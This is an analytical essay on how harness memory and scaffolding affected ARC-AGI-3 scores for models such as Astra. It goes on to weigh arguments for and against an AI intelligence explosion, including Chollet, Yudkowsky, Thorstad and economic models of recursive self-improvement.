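According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

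The score depends on the number of moves. If a good human player needs h moves for a level and the AI system needs a, the level score is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. But the foundation stops a system at about five times the human number of moves, so a system that finished every level just before that limit would score about 4 per cent. A score below 1 per cent means the system left most of the levels unfinished.

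### Two scores for one model

On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on a private set of 55 games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

Neither harness gave Astra any information about the games, but they differed in what Astra could remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only its written notes after each move. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

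ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much private reasoning the model does before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no private reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the scaffolding, or harness, raised the score more than the reasoning setting did. That is true of these runs, but the headline goes too far, because an older model would not have reached 99.9 per cent just by getting its memory back.

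The table shows no fixed share of the score that can be credited to the model, because the gains from harness and effort depend on each other. Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter adds 61.5 points when effort is set to none and 35.9 points when it is at maximum. Raising effort from none to maximum adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the adapter, where there was little room left to improve.

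In the Standard harness, the low reasoning setting did worse than no reasoning. This could be chance, or it could be because a model with no private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. On the low setting, the model does a little of that work in private reasoning, which is then lost.

Better memory also reduced the number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, that the agent used. In games that both harnesses solved at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

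With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. But the run cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra interacted very little with each game but used a great deal of computation, so the main expense in this setting was computation rather than interaction with the environment.

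### Other tests that hold the model fixed

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it began to drop the oldest moves too. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

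OpenAI's explanation is convincing, even though the company had an obvious interest in a higher score. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness removed reasoning the model had learned to use. Chollet partly accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer.

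Purpose-built harnesses can have even larger effects, though less reliably. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model run Python code to search its own record of past moves. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without this harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this pair of games that gains from a purpose-built harness do not carry over to games its designers have not seen. But the paper names three other games as the designers' targets, so the two results may only show that the harness supplied what one game required and the other did not. The paper also concludes that models have no trouble perceiving the pictures, since a model with the right strategy can win. However, a harness that runs code on past pictures could have helped with perception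 as well as strategy, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on these games. If so, part of what a good harness supplies is help with perception rather than memory.

The software company Agno tested Google's small model gemini-3.7-flash on public games with and without notes written by GPT-5.6, changing nothing else. The model scored 37.3 without the notes and 96.4 with them, and it produced a third as much text when it had them. Agno was testing its own product, and if the notes covered the same games, the model was in effect reading a walkthrough. Even so, the model's ability depended on a record outside it, as Otto's ability depended on his notebook.

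Adding machinery does not always improve performance. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in its 2026 competition scored highest with all its extra machinery switched off.

### The same harness with better models

On the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in about six months.

| When | Model | Score on the unpublished games |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
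| By 30 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The June figure comes from Karten's *Continual Harness*, and the two July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The figures first published for March were slightly different, with The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* giving a best score of 0.37 per cent against a stricter human baseline that the foundation later relaxed.

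Most of this rise must come from the models, because the harness was no more helpful in September than in March. The comparison between companies is less reliable. The Decoder says ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface without features that Anthropic's already had, which would have exaggerated Opus 5's lead over Sol. But this cannot explain the rise among OpenAI's own models, from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7.8 for Sol and 62.7 for Astra.

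Developers may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles. Opus 5 came out after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. If he is right, part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores reflects practice at one kind of game rather than a broader ability to learn new ones.

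The results also allow a rough comparison between a better model and a better memory. Sol, the older model, scored 38.3 per cent on the public games with its reasoning preserved. Astra, the newer model, did better even without that help, scoring 62.7 per cent on the unpublished games, which are harder. Both changes made a large difference, and neither made the other unnecessary.

### Ability in the whole system, or in a model that needs less help

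A defender of situated cognition can point to the comparisons that hold the model fixed. In one, the model scored 13 or 38 per cent depending on what surrounded it, and in another, 63 or nearly 100 per cent. Nobody could have predicted these scores from the model alone, just as nobody could predict the coffee carrier's walk from the person alone.

The rival view is that scaffolding makes up for weaknesses that better models will not have. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers first used this technique to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later developed the idea into o1, a model that reasons this way without being asked. The paper predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will also be built into models.

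Better models also raised scores more than scaffolding did on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test with static puzzles. In December 2025, the best result that ARC Prize had verified came from a scaffold that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers repeatedly. It scored 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle, while the best commercial model without such a system scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20. By July 2026, Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent.

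Better models can also write their own scaffolding, so improving the model can improve its surroundings without an engineer's help. In PRO-LONG, Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. In the maze, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat when it met the guards, and a third to predict the patrols. Even in the Standard harness, where it could not run code, it invented a compact notation for its notes, using "Extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record two steps of a plan for moving coloured mechanisms. Karten's Continual Harness applies this idea more generally, with a model that stores its own memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions.

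A model that writes its own tools still needs something outside itself to test them. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement, found that the demonstrated gains are strongest where a reliable external check exists, such as a proof checker or a program's test results. They also cite work by Huang and others in which models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. In the maze, the game provided the check on the model's map by showing where the patrols really went.

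The existing scores aren't enough to determine whether better models need less help. Restoring memory multiplied Sol's score by 2.9 and Astra's by 1.6, but Astra gained more points (37 compared with 25). The two models also played different sets of games, and Astra had nearly reached the maximum score.

### An experiment to separate the two readings

A better experiment would test several generations of models on new games, hard enough that no system gets close to a perfect score. Each model would play with a minimal harness, one built by experts, and one the model had built for itself on practice games. All three conditions would allow the same number of moves and the same amount of computation. The following scores are invented to show what the results might look like.

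| Model and outcome | Minimal harness | Expert-built harness | Self-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| Newer model, if it still depends on engineers | 40% | 80% | 45% |
| Newer model, if it needs less scaffolding | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Newer model, if it writes its own scaffolding | 40% | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, the model has improved but someone else must still build its surroundings. In the third, the surroundings hardly matter any more. In the fourth, both readings are partly right, because the ability still depends on the whole system, but improving the model is enough to improve the rest.

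Researchers could then give the older model the tools that the newer one had built. If its score rose from 12 to nearly 80 per cent, most of the newer model's advantage would come from the tools, which anyone could copy. If the score barely rose, the tools would help only a model able to use them. Agno's test was a step in this direction, but a convincing version would need games that whoever wrote the notes had never played.

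The experiment would show whether engineers or the model must improve the tools. This result would not depend on whether the tools count as part of the agent's mind.

Some of the new games should also keep running while the agent thinks. ARC-AGI-3's games wait for the player, so an hour of computation before a move costs money but changes nothing in the game. In a real-time game, a harness that took a minute to search its memory could lose to one that stored less but responded immediately.

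## The argument from dependence on an environment to no runaway gains

An agent's score can depend heavily on its memory and tools, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* goes much further, concluding from this kind of dependence that no AI system could set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. Many of his colleagues thought otherwise. The essay's opening, available from the Lifeboat Foundation, cites a 2015 survey in which 29 per cent of the AI researchers who responded considered an explosion likely or highly likely, and another 21 per cent a serious possibility.

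His argument has five steps:

1. No problem-solver is general. Each one is specialised for some range of problems.
2. Human intelligence is tied to a human body, human surroundings and human culture.
3. At present, people's surroundings limit what they achieve, and their brains do not.
4. If one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks or work against it.
5. Self-improving systems therefore progress at a roughly linear rate, and AI will do the same.

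Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote its reply, disputes the whole chain of argument. But one can accept the first two steps and still expect an explosion, since neither step is about speed. David Chalmers and Andy Clark argued together that Otto's notebook is part of Otto's memory, yet Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, treats Chalmers as one of the hypothesis's two leading philosophical defenders.

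### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Chollet bases the first step on the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that no method beats chance on average across all possible problems. For example, three coin flips have eight possible sequences. Two of them begin with two heads, and one of those ends in heads and the other in tails. Someone who guesses heads after seeing two heads will be right in one case and wrong in the other, and guessing tails does equally well. The same is true after every other opening, so if all eight sequences count equally, every method of guessing is right half the time.

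Counting them equally amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Someone who believed this would still give tails an even chance after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule instead assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely, so it gives heads a probability of 3/4 after two heads and 1001/1002 after a thousand.

We can measure how much the assumption helps and hurts prediction by scoring each predictor on how much the results surprise it. A result to which it gave a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to its score, a result to which it gave 1/4 adds two bits, and so on. The table gives the total scores over 100 flips, where lower is better.

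| Sequence of 100 flips | Always 50% heads | Laplace's rule | Always 73% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heads in no particular order | 100 | 103 | 117 |
| 73 heads in no particular order | 100 | 87 | 84 |
| 7 heads in no particular order | 100 | 41 | 179 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 100 | 96 | 140 |

Laplace's rule does 3 bits worse than plain guessing when half the flips are heads, but 13 or 59 bits better when the coin is biased. The theorem holds because most possible sequences have about as many heads as tails, so over all sequences the many small losses cancel the few large savings. But a learner only has to predict the sequences that its own environment produces. In Yudkowsky's example, people can work on the Moon, for which evolution never prepared them, because the regularities they rely on hold there too.

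In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, still use the theorem to argue against general intelligence, but they also give an argument that doesn't need it. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is any good at chess. He is brilliant by human standards, but it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They argue that people look general only to themselves, because they can't perceive the tasks at which they are hopeless.

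Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the limits of human ability, but those limits don't support Chollet's conclusion. If the best human chess player is poor at chess by any absolute standard, then human ability is a low limit to set for machines. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want systems that can learn to outdo people at anything important. The intelligence explosion that Good described also starts from one speciality, the design of machines, so a system specialised in that alone could start it.

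### An octopus body and a game of Go

Chollet defends the second step by imagining a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts the brain would learn to control eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes that sit in a moving head. He also relies on poorly documented cases of feral children.

Yudkowsky accepts that the brain's movement areas may be specialised in this way. But he expects that people at a console could use their general intelligence to learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, as they learned to fly aeroplanes, or could train a program to do it. His more important reply is that an AI system could need some experience without needing much. If it took three days to master an octopus's body, the need for that experience would hardly have slowed it down.

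The three-day figure comes from AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no sharp boundary between Go and more general problems, so he thinks a future system might surpass human reasoning and scientific method in a similar way. He argues that human civilisation also taught itself, without lessons from aliens.

This is one of the weakest parts of his reply. The rules of Go supply a perfect simulator, so a program can calculate exactly what any move does to the board, determine with certainty who won, and play as many games as its processors allow. For most of the world, we have no such rules. A chemist can't work out from rules alone whether a new drug damages the liver, and a program trained on a mistaken simulation would learn the wrong chemistry.

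Self-play also uses an enormous amount of experience. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a commentary on Chollet's 2019 paper, gives the example of OpenAI Five, which needed 45,000 years of game time to learn the video game Dota 2. Professional players need a few years. Even then, people who had practised against the program for a few days could beat it. Because Dota runs on computers, OpenAI could fit those years into a practical training period. If the game could be played only at its normal speed, a thousand copies playing at once would have needed 45 years.

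Yudkowsky was right that rapid learning would spread beyond board games. The clearest case is mathematics, where a program can often check the answer, as it can in a board game. AI research is a less clear case because, although its experiments run on computers, the only certain way to know whether a new training method works at full scale is to train a large model with it. That can occupy thousands of chips for months. An AI researcher would learn much faster than a chemist in some parts of the job, but would never have the unlimited trials that AlphaGo Zero had.

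### Geniuses and chimpanzees

The third step depends mainly on Chollet's observation that people with the highest IQs mostly lead ordinary lives. If brains were what limited achievement, he argues, these people would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and would "take over the world". In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he describes intelligence as the meeting of a great problem-solver with a great problem, and suggests that many people as gifted as Einstein never meet such a problem.

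Einstein is an awkward example because he published special relativity while still working at the patent office. But physics in 1905 had great problems for someone like him to work on, so his career fits the view that achievement takes both ability and opportunity. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, agreed with this part of the essay in a 2017 blog post, writing that some individuals have profoundly changed history, but usually not through intelligence alone. He mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and lived in obscurity as an adult.

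Yudkowsky answers that human brains are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much about what a very different mind could do. Nobody has a brain 100 times the normal size or one that runs 10,000 times as fast. Sexual reproduction also keeps people similar. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Their children would probably lose the combination, so natural selection could hardly build on it. Whole new abilities must therefore be nearly universal, and geniuses differ from other people only in details.

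Chalmers draws the opposite conclusion from the same narrow range of human intelligence. He proposes that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. These objections seem right, and similar ones apply to Chollet. Geniuses differ too little from other people to show whether a much better brain would change little or a great deal.

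A chimpanzee's brain is also one part of a larger system that includes a body and an environment, so Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's argument doesn't prove that humans can achieve little more than chimpanzees. Humans live on the same planet as chimpanzees, yet only humans have built rockets. Anyone who argues that a better brain makes little difference in the same world has to explain why humans have achieved so much more.

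The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence of how large the gains could be, but it doesn't show that they come quickly. Chollet points out that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Modern humans had existed for well over 100,000 years by then. They needed all that time, and a great deal of accumulated culture, to get from a better brain to the first writing. Yudkowsky expects machines to be faster partly because they can copy knowledge, whereas every human child starts from nothing. He may be right, but the comparison doesn't support that claim.

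### Large gains below a ceiling

In the fourth step, Chollet argues that the rest of the system will always hold back whichever part improves itself. He writes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky tests this by supposing that AI researchers could think a thousand times faster in a virtual world, where they had computers but couldn't run new experiments in physics or biology. If brains were not a significant bottleneck, AI would advance no faster there than it does now.

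Yudkowsky guesses that progress would be about 50 times as fast, rather than a thousand, because the researchers would have to run smaller experiments that finished sooner. He also guesses that if processors were a thousand times faster but researchers thought at their normal speed, progress would be at most five times as fast.

A simple formula relates such guesses to the size of the bottleneck. Let p be the share of the time that goes on the part to be accelerated, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the unchanged part and p/s for the faster part, so

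overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If the overall speed-up S is known, the formula can be turned round to give the share:

p = (1 − 1/S)/(1 − 1/s)

With s = 1,000, a fiftyfold overall speed-up implies that p is about 98 per cent, and a fivefold one implies about 80 per cent. The overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s is.

| Share accelerated (p) | Speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Speed-up if that part is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
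|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 47.7 | 50 |

Chollet is right that gains have a ceiling in every row. But at the ceiling in the last row, researchers would make ten years of progress in about ten weeks. Even at 80 per cent, they would need only two years. A bottleneck can rule out unlimited gains and still allow gains large enough to change the world, so the dispute should be over the size of p.

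Yudkowsky's two guesses don't help much with that. They can't both describe the same fixed routine, because if thinking took 98 per cent of the time, computing could take at most 2 per cent, and faster processors would hardly matter. The guesses are compatible only if researchers change how they work. With very fast processors, for example, they might run a hundred quick tests when they would once have spent a week deciding which test to run. The percentages express his intuitions in a common form, and nobody has measured them by timing researchers.

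Thorstad applies the same arithmetic, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to the processes that make up an algorithm. He also lists processes outside the algorithm that are hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. He concludes that if any major bottleneck remains, self-improvement will slow down.

The point about factories is strong, since nobody can build a chip plant in a day. The limit on algorithms is less certain, because a better algorithm can skip steps. To find a name in an unsorted list of a million, a program may have to check every entry. If the list is in alphabetical order, the program can look in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. It finds the name in about 20 steps, even though no component of the computer runs faster.

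Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to find similar ways around other bottlenecks. He points out that the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. This is a fair reply to the claim that bottlenecks always stop growth, but farmers took centuries to overcome some of theirs. He also suggests that an AI system able to design proteins could build its own biological machinery and stop depending on human industry. The system would first have to make the proteins and test them, so the example assumes the disputed point, that the physical steps would go quickly.

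Chollet thinks communication also limits gains in intelligence, because a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. He attributes the group's loss to the slowness of speech and expects machines to share information much faster. The game suggests that human groups are a poor guide to how well machines could cooperate. But it can't show that a single mind could replace a large organisation, because one person can understand an entire chess position but not an entire chip factory.

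### Linear, exponential or faster

Chollet's final step is a claim about history. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics moves at roughly its 1920 pace. More generally, he denies that any complex system in the real world follows the equation

X(t + 1) = a · X(t), with a greater than 1

which describes exponential growth. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has done roughly this. At 3 per cent a year, which is close to its average since the middle of the twentieth century, an economy doubles about every 23 years. Every input that the economy needed, he adds, must either have kept up or been replaced by something else.

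The world economy is a good counterexample to the general claim, but it is weak evidence about AI. At 3 per cent a year, an economy takes more than 230 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow to count as an explosion. The world economy has also grown partly by adding workers and machines, so it is not an example of one component improving by itself. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He attributes this to badly run human institutions and expects a single unified agent to do better, but he leaves the evidence for another discussion.

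Barak takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that a few brilliant minds don't drive progress, but he thinks science has been accelerating because it keeps improving its own tools. Quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and physicists now use computers to simulate physics. Barak accepts that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would bring discoveries sooner. He expects progress to keep accelerating in the more familiar way, through better tools and understanding, and sees little use in imagining computing systems as a new species.

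Barak and Chollet both attribute much of human ability to tools outside the brain, yet they disagree about whether progress is speeding up. Reliance on tools therefore doesn't settle the question. It may even make acceleration easier, because an AI system could improve the tools as well as itself.

Part of the disagreement is also about units. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of fields such as chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. But chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries is largely a matter of judgement.

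### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad's argument doesn't require progress to be linear. He is arguing against the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as requiring growth to keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and defenders of the hypothesis usually expect faster growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

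Thorstad argues that a forecast like this requires exceptionally strong evidence, and that fast growth so far isn't enough. In 1960, researchers projected from past growth that the human population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion and is growing more slowly than it was in 1960.

His main evidence is that research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easy discoveries. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Each unit of research effort became about 18 times less productive over that period.

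Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them. He also expects physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

The transistor figures can support either side. They show that ideas became harder to find, but that exponential progress continued for decades because research effort grew even faster. In ordinary research, the extra effort has to come from outside, through new graduates and larger budgets. An AI system that could do research would add to this effort itself, and each improvement to the system might add more. Whether growth then speeds up or fades depends on whether the effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and on how much can be done without more chips.

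Thorstad also questions what the forecast means. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people believe. But if intelligence rises more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference. Still, he is right that anyone who predicts a thousandfold increase in intelligence should explain what such a machine could do that one with a hundredfold increase could not.

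His case is much weaker against smaller intelligence explosions. He concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A fiftyfold speed-up that lasted a year and then died away would not be a singularity by his definition, but it would still fit fifty years of research into that year.

### Intelligence as a ratio

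Chollet now bases his argument on the definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper, as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that great skill at Go doesn't prove intelligence in this sense, because developers can raise a system's skill with training data and built-in knowledge. According to The Decoder, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

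The new definition allows for degrees of generality, which the first step of the 2017 argument seemed to deny. Chollet now calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense", a phrase that Goldfeder and colleagues criticise as a contradiction. The definition also weakens Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo Zero, because that system became extremely skilled through a vast amount of practice. Yudkowsky could reply that he cares about what a system can do, and is happy for critics to use another word for it.

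In March 2026 posts quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Chollet added that this efficiency has an upper limit. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio and compares raising it to "making the ball rounder", which stops mattering once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He thinks the smartest people are not quite at the limit. Machines will also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he believes people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

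The coin predictors show that this idea holds better for some problems than others, because how close a method is to the limit depends on the problem. For a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, even a predictor that knows the bias has a loss of about 84 bits per 100 flips, because the flips are random. Laplace's rule has a loss of 87 bits, so it can improve by only 3. On the repeating sequence of heads, tails and tails, the rule has a loss of 96 bits, while someone who spots the pattern has almost no loss after the first few flips.

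Some real problems probably resemble the biased coin. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. Other problems turned out to have a lot of structure that people had missed. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had notebooks, databases and supercomputers for decades but could not solve the problem. Towell attributes this to the fact that a notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can still consider only about seven of them together.

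Towell also uses the no-free-lunch theorem against Chollet. If no method is best for all problems, then human intelligence can be close to optimal only for some range of them, presumably the range that mattered to our ancestors. This is a better use of the theorem than Chollet's in 2017, because it concerns which regularities a mind is suited to and doesn't assume a world without regularities. It doesn't prove that human minds are far from the limit on any given problem, such as AI research. AlphaFold is evidence that they can be far from the limit, but it also depended on its environment, since it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

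Even if people are close to the limit, machines could still achieve much more in total. An engine's efficiency has a fixed upper limit, but a country can generate more power by building more engines. Noah Smith makes a similar point about copies of AI systems on his blog, Noahpinion. The number of people grows slowly or not at all, whereas companies can run more AI systems whenever they build more data centres. Smith expects something like another industrial revolution to follow, even if no machine is much cleverer than a person.

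*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise rejects the idea that intelligence is a single linear quantity, and warns against judging a system's general ability from one blunder or one excellent test result. If that is right, it may be more useful to ask which parts of AI research machines can do, and how much that speeds up the whole process, than to ask how far they can rise above the human level. More copies of a system would help with those parts, but each copy needs chips and electricity to run, and experiments to test its ideas.

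## Feedback in AI research: models, measurements and interviews

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) turn the claim that bottlenecks limit AI progress into a question that AI companies could answer by measuring how much a gain in one generation of models adds to the next.

### The strength of a loop

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that developers need to reach a given level of capability. If a new method produces an equally good model with half the compute, A doubles. By one simple measure, better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

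When A rises, it affects later research directly, because researchers start from a better position but have already used the easiest ideas. It also gives developers a more capable model for the same training compute, and that model can help find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this indirect effect the core feedback loop.

They get the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps, and then they add the loops together. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability raises the amount of improvement per year by 1.2 per cent. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If the direct effect is 0.2, the total is 0.8. In general,

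total = direct effect + (efficiency to capability) × (capability to improvement)

The critical value is 1, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient has to improve by twice as much each year to keep the same percentage growth. With a total of 0.8, doubling efficiency raises the yearly improvement by only 74 per cent, so percentage growth slows. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1, percentage growth rises even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

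The following table shows an invented case in which efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year and the total stays constant.

| Total | Yearly growth rate after a tenfold rise | Yearly growth rate after a thousandfold rise | Years to reach a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% | 25% | 14.9 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 6.9 |
| 1.2 | 158% | 398% | 3.7 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe growth below the threshold as "fizzling out", but efficiency in the first row still rises a thousandfold in 15 years. So even if AI research cannot accelerate by itself, AI could keep improving for years.

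In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, and studies of software and AI suggest the same. Any acceleration would therefore have to come from the other loops. Automation alone does not guarantee acceleration, because the total across all loops could still be 0.8 even if AI systems did every research job. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not account for this possibility.

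In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) independently derives a closely related threshold. He compares how much each gain helps later research with how quickly research gets harder. The ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, so gains amplify if it is above 1 and die away if it is below. In his simplest model, extra chips and researchers speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress is poor evidence that AI has begun to amplify its own gains.

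Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement reaches a finished successor. If the number is 2, a small gain can at most double once per development cycle, however fast the research goes. At that rate, a company that takes six months to train and test each successor would need at least 20 months to multiply a gain tenfold. Laboratories also learn from one another. If each of two laboratories has a number of 0.7 on its own and passes on another 0.4 to its rival, neither would amplify its gains alone, but together they would, with a number of 1.1.

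### When AI improves only half of the work

Chollet's factory line, in which the slower parts hold back the faster ones, has a counterpart in the economists' model. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose compute costs add up, and let A1 and A2 be their efficiencies. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost,

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If A1 and A2 are both 2, each process takes half a unit of input and A is 1. If AI then makes the second process ten times as efficient, its input falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the total falls to 0.55, and A rises to 1.82. Even if the second process took no input at all, A could not rise above 2.

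The model has the same ceiling as a project in which only half of the work gets faster, and its feedback weakens as the second process improves. The elasticity of A with respect to A2 equals the second process's share of the total cost, which falls from 0.5 to 0.09 after the tenfold improvement. A loop that runs through the second process therefore loses more than four fifths of its strength, and the initial acceleration may turn out to be a temporary "growth spurt".

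If AI also made the first process ten times as efficient, A would rise to 10. The outcome depends on whether AI can improve the remaining processes too. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are cheap to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures, which are expensive to test. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can become at most twice as efficient.

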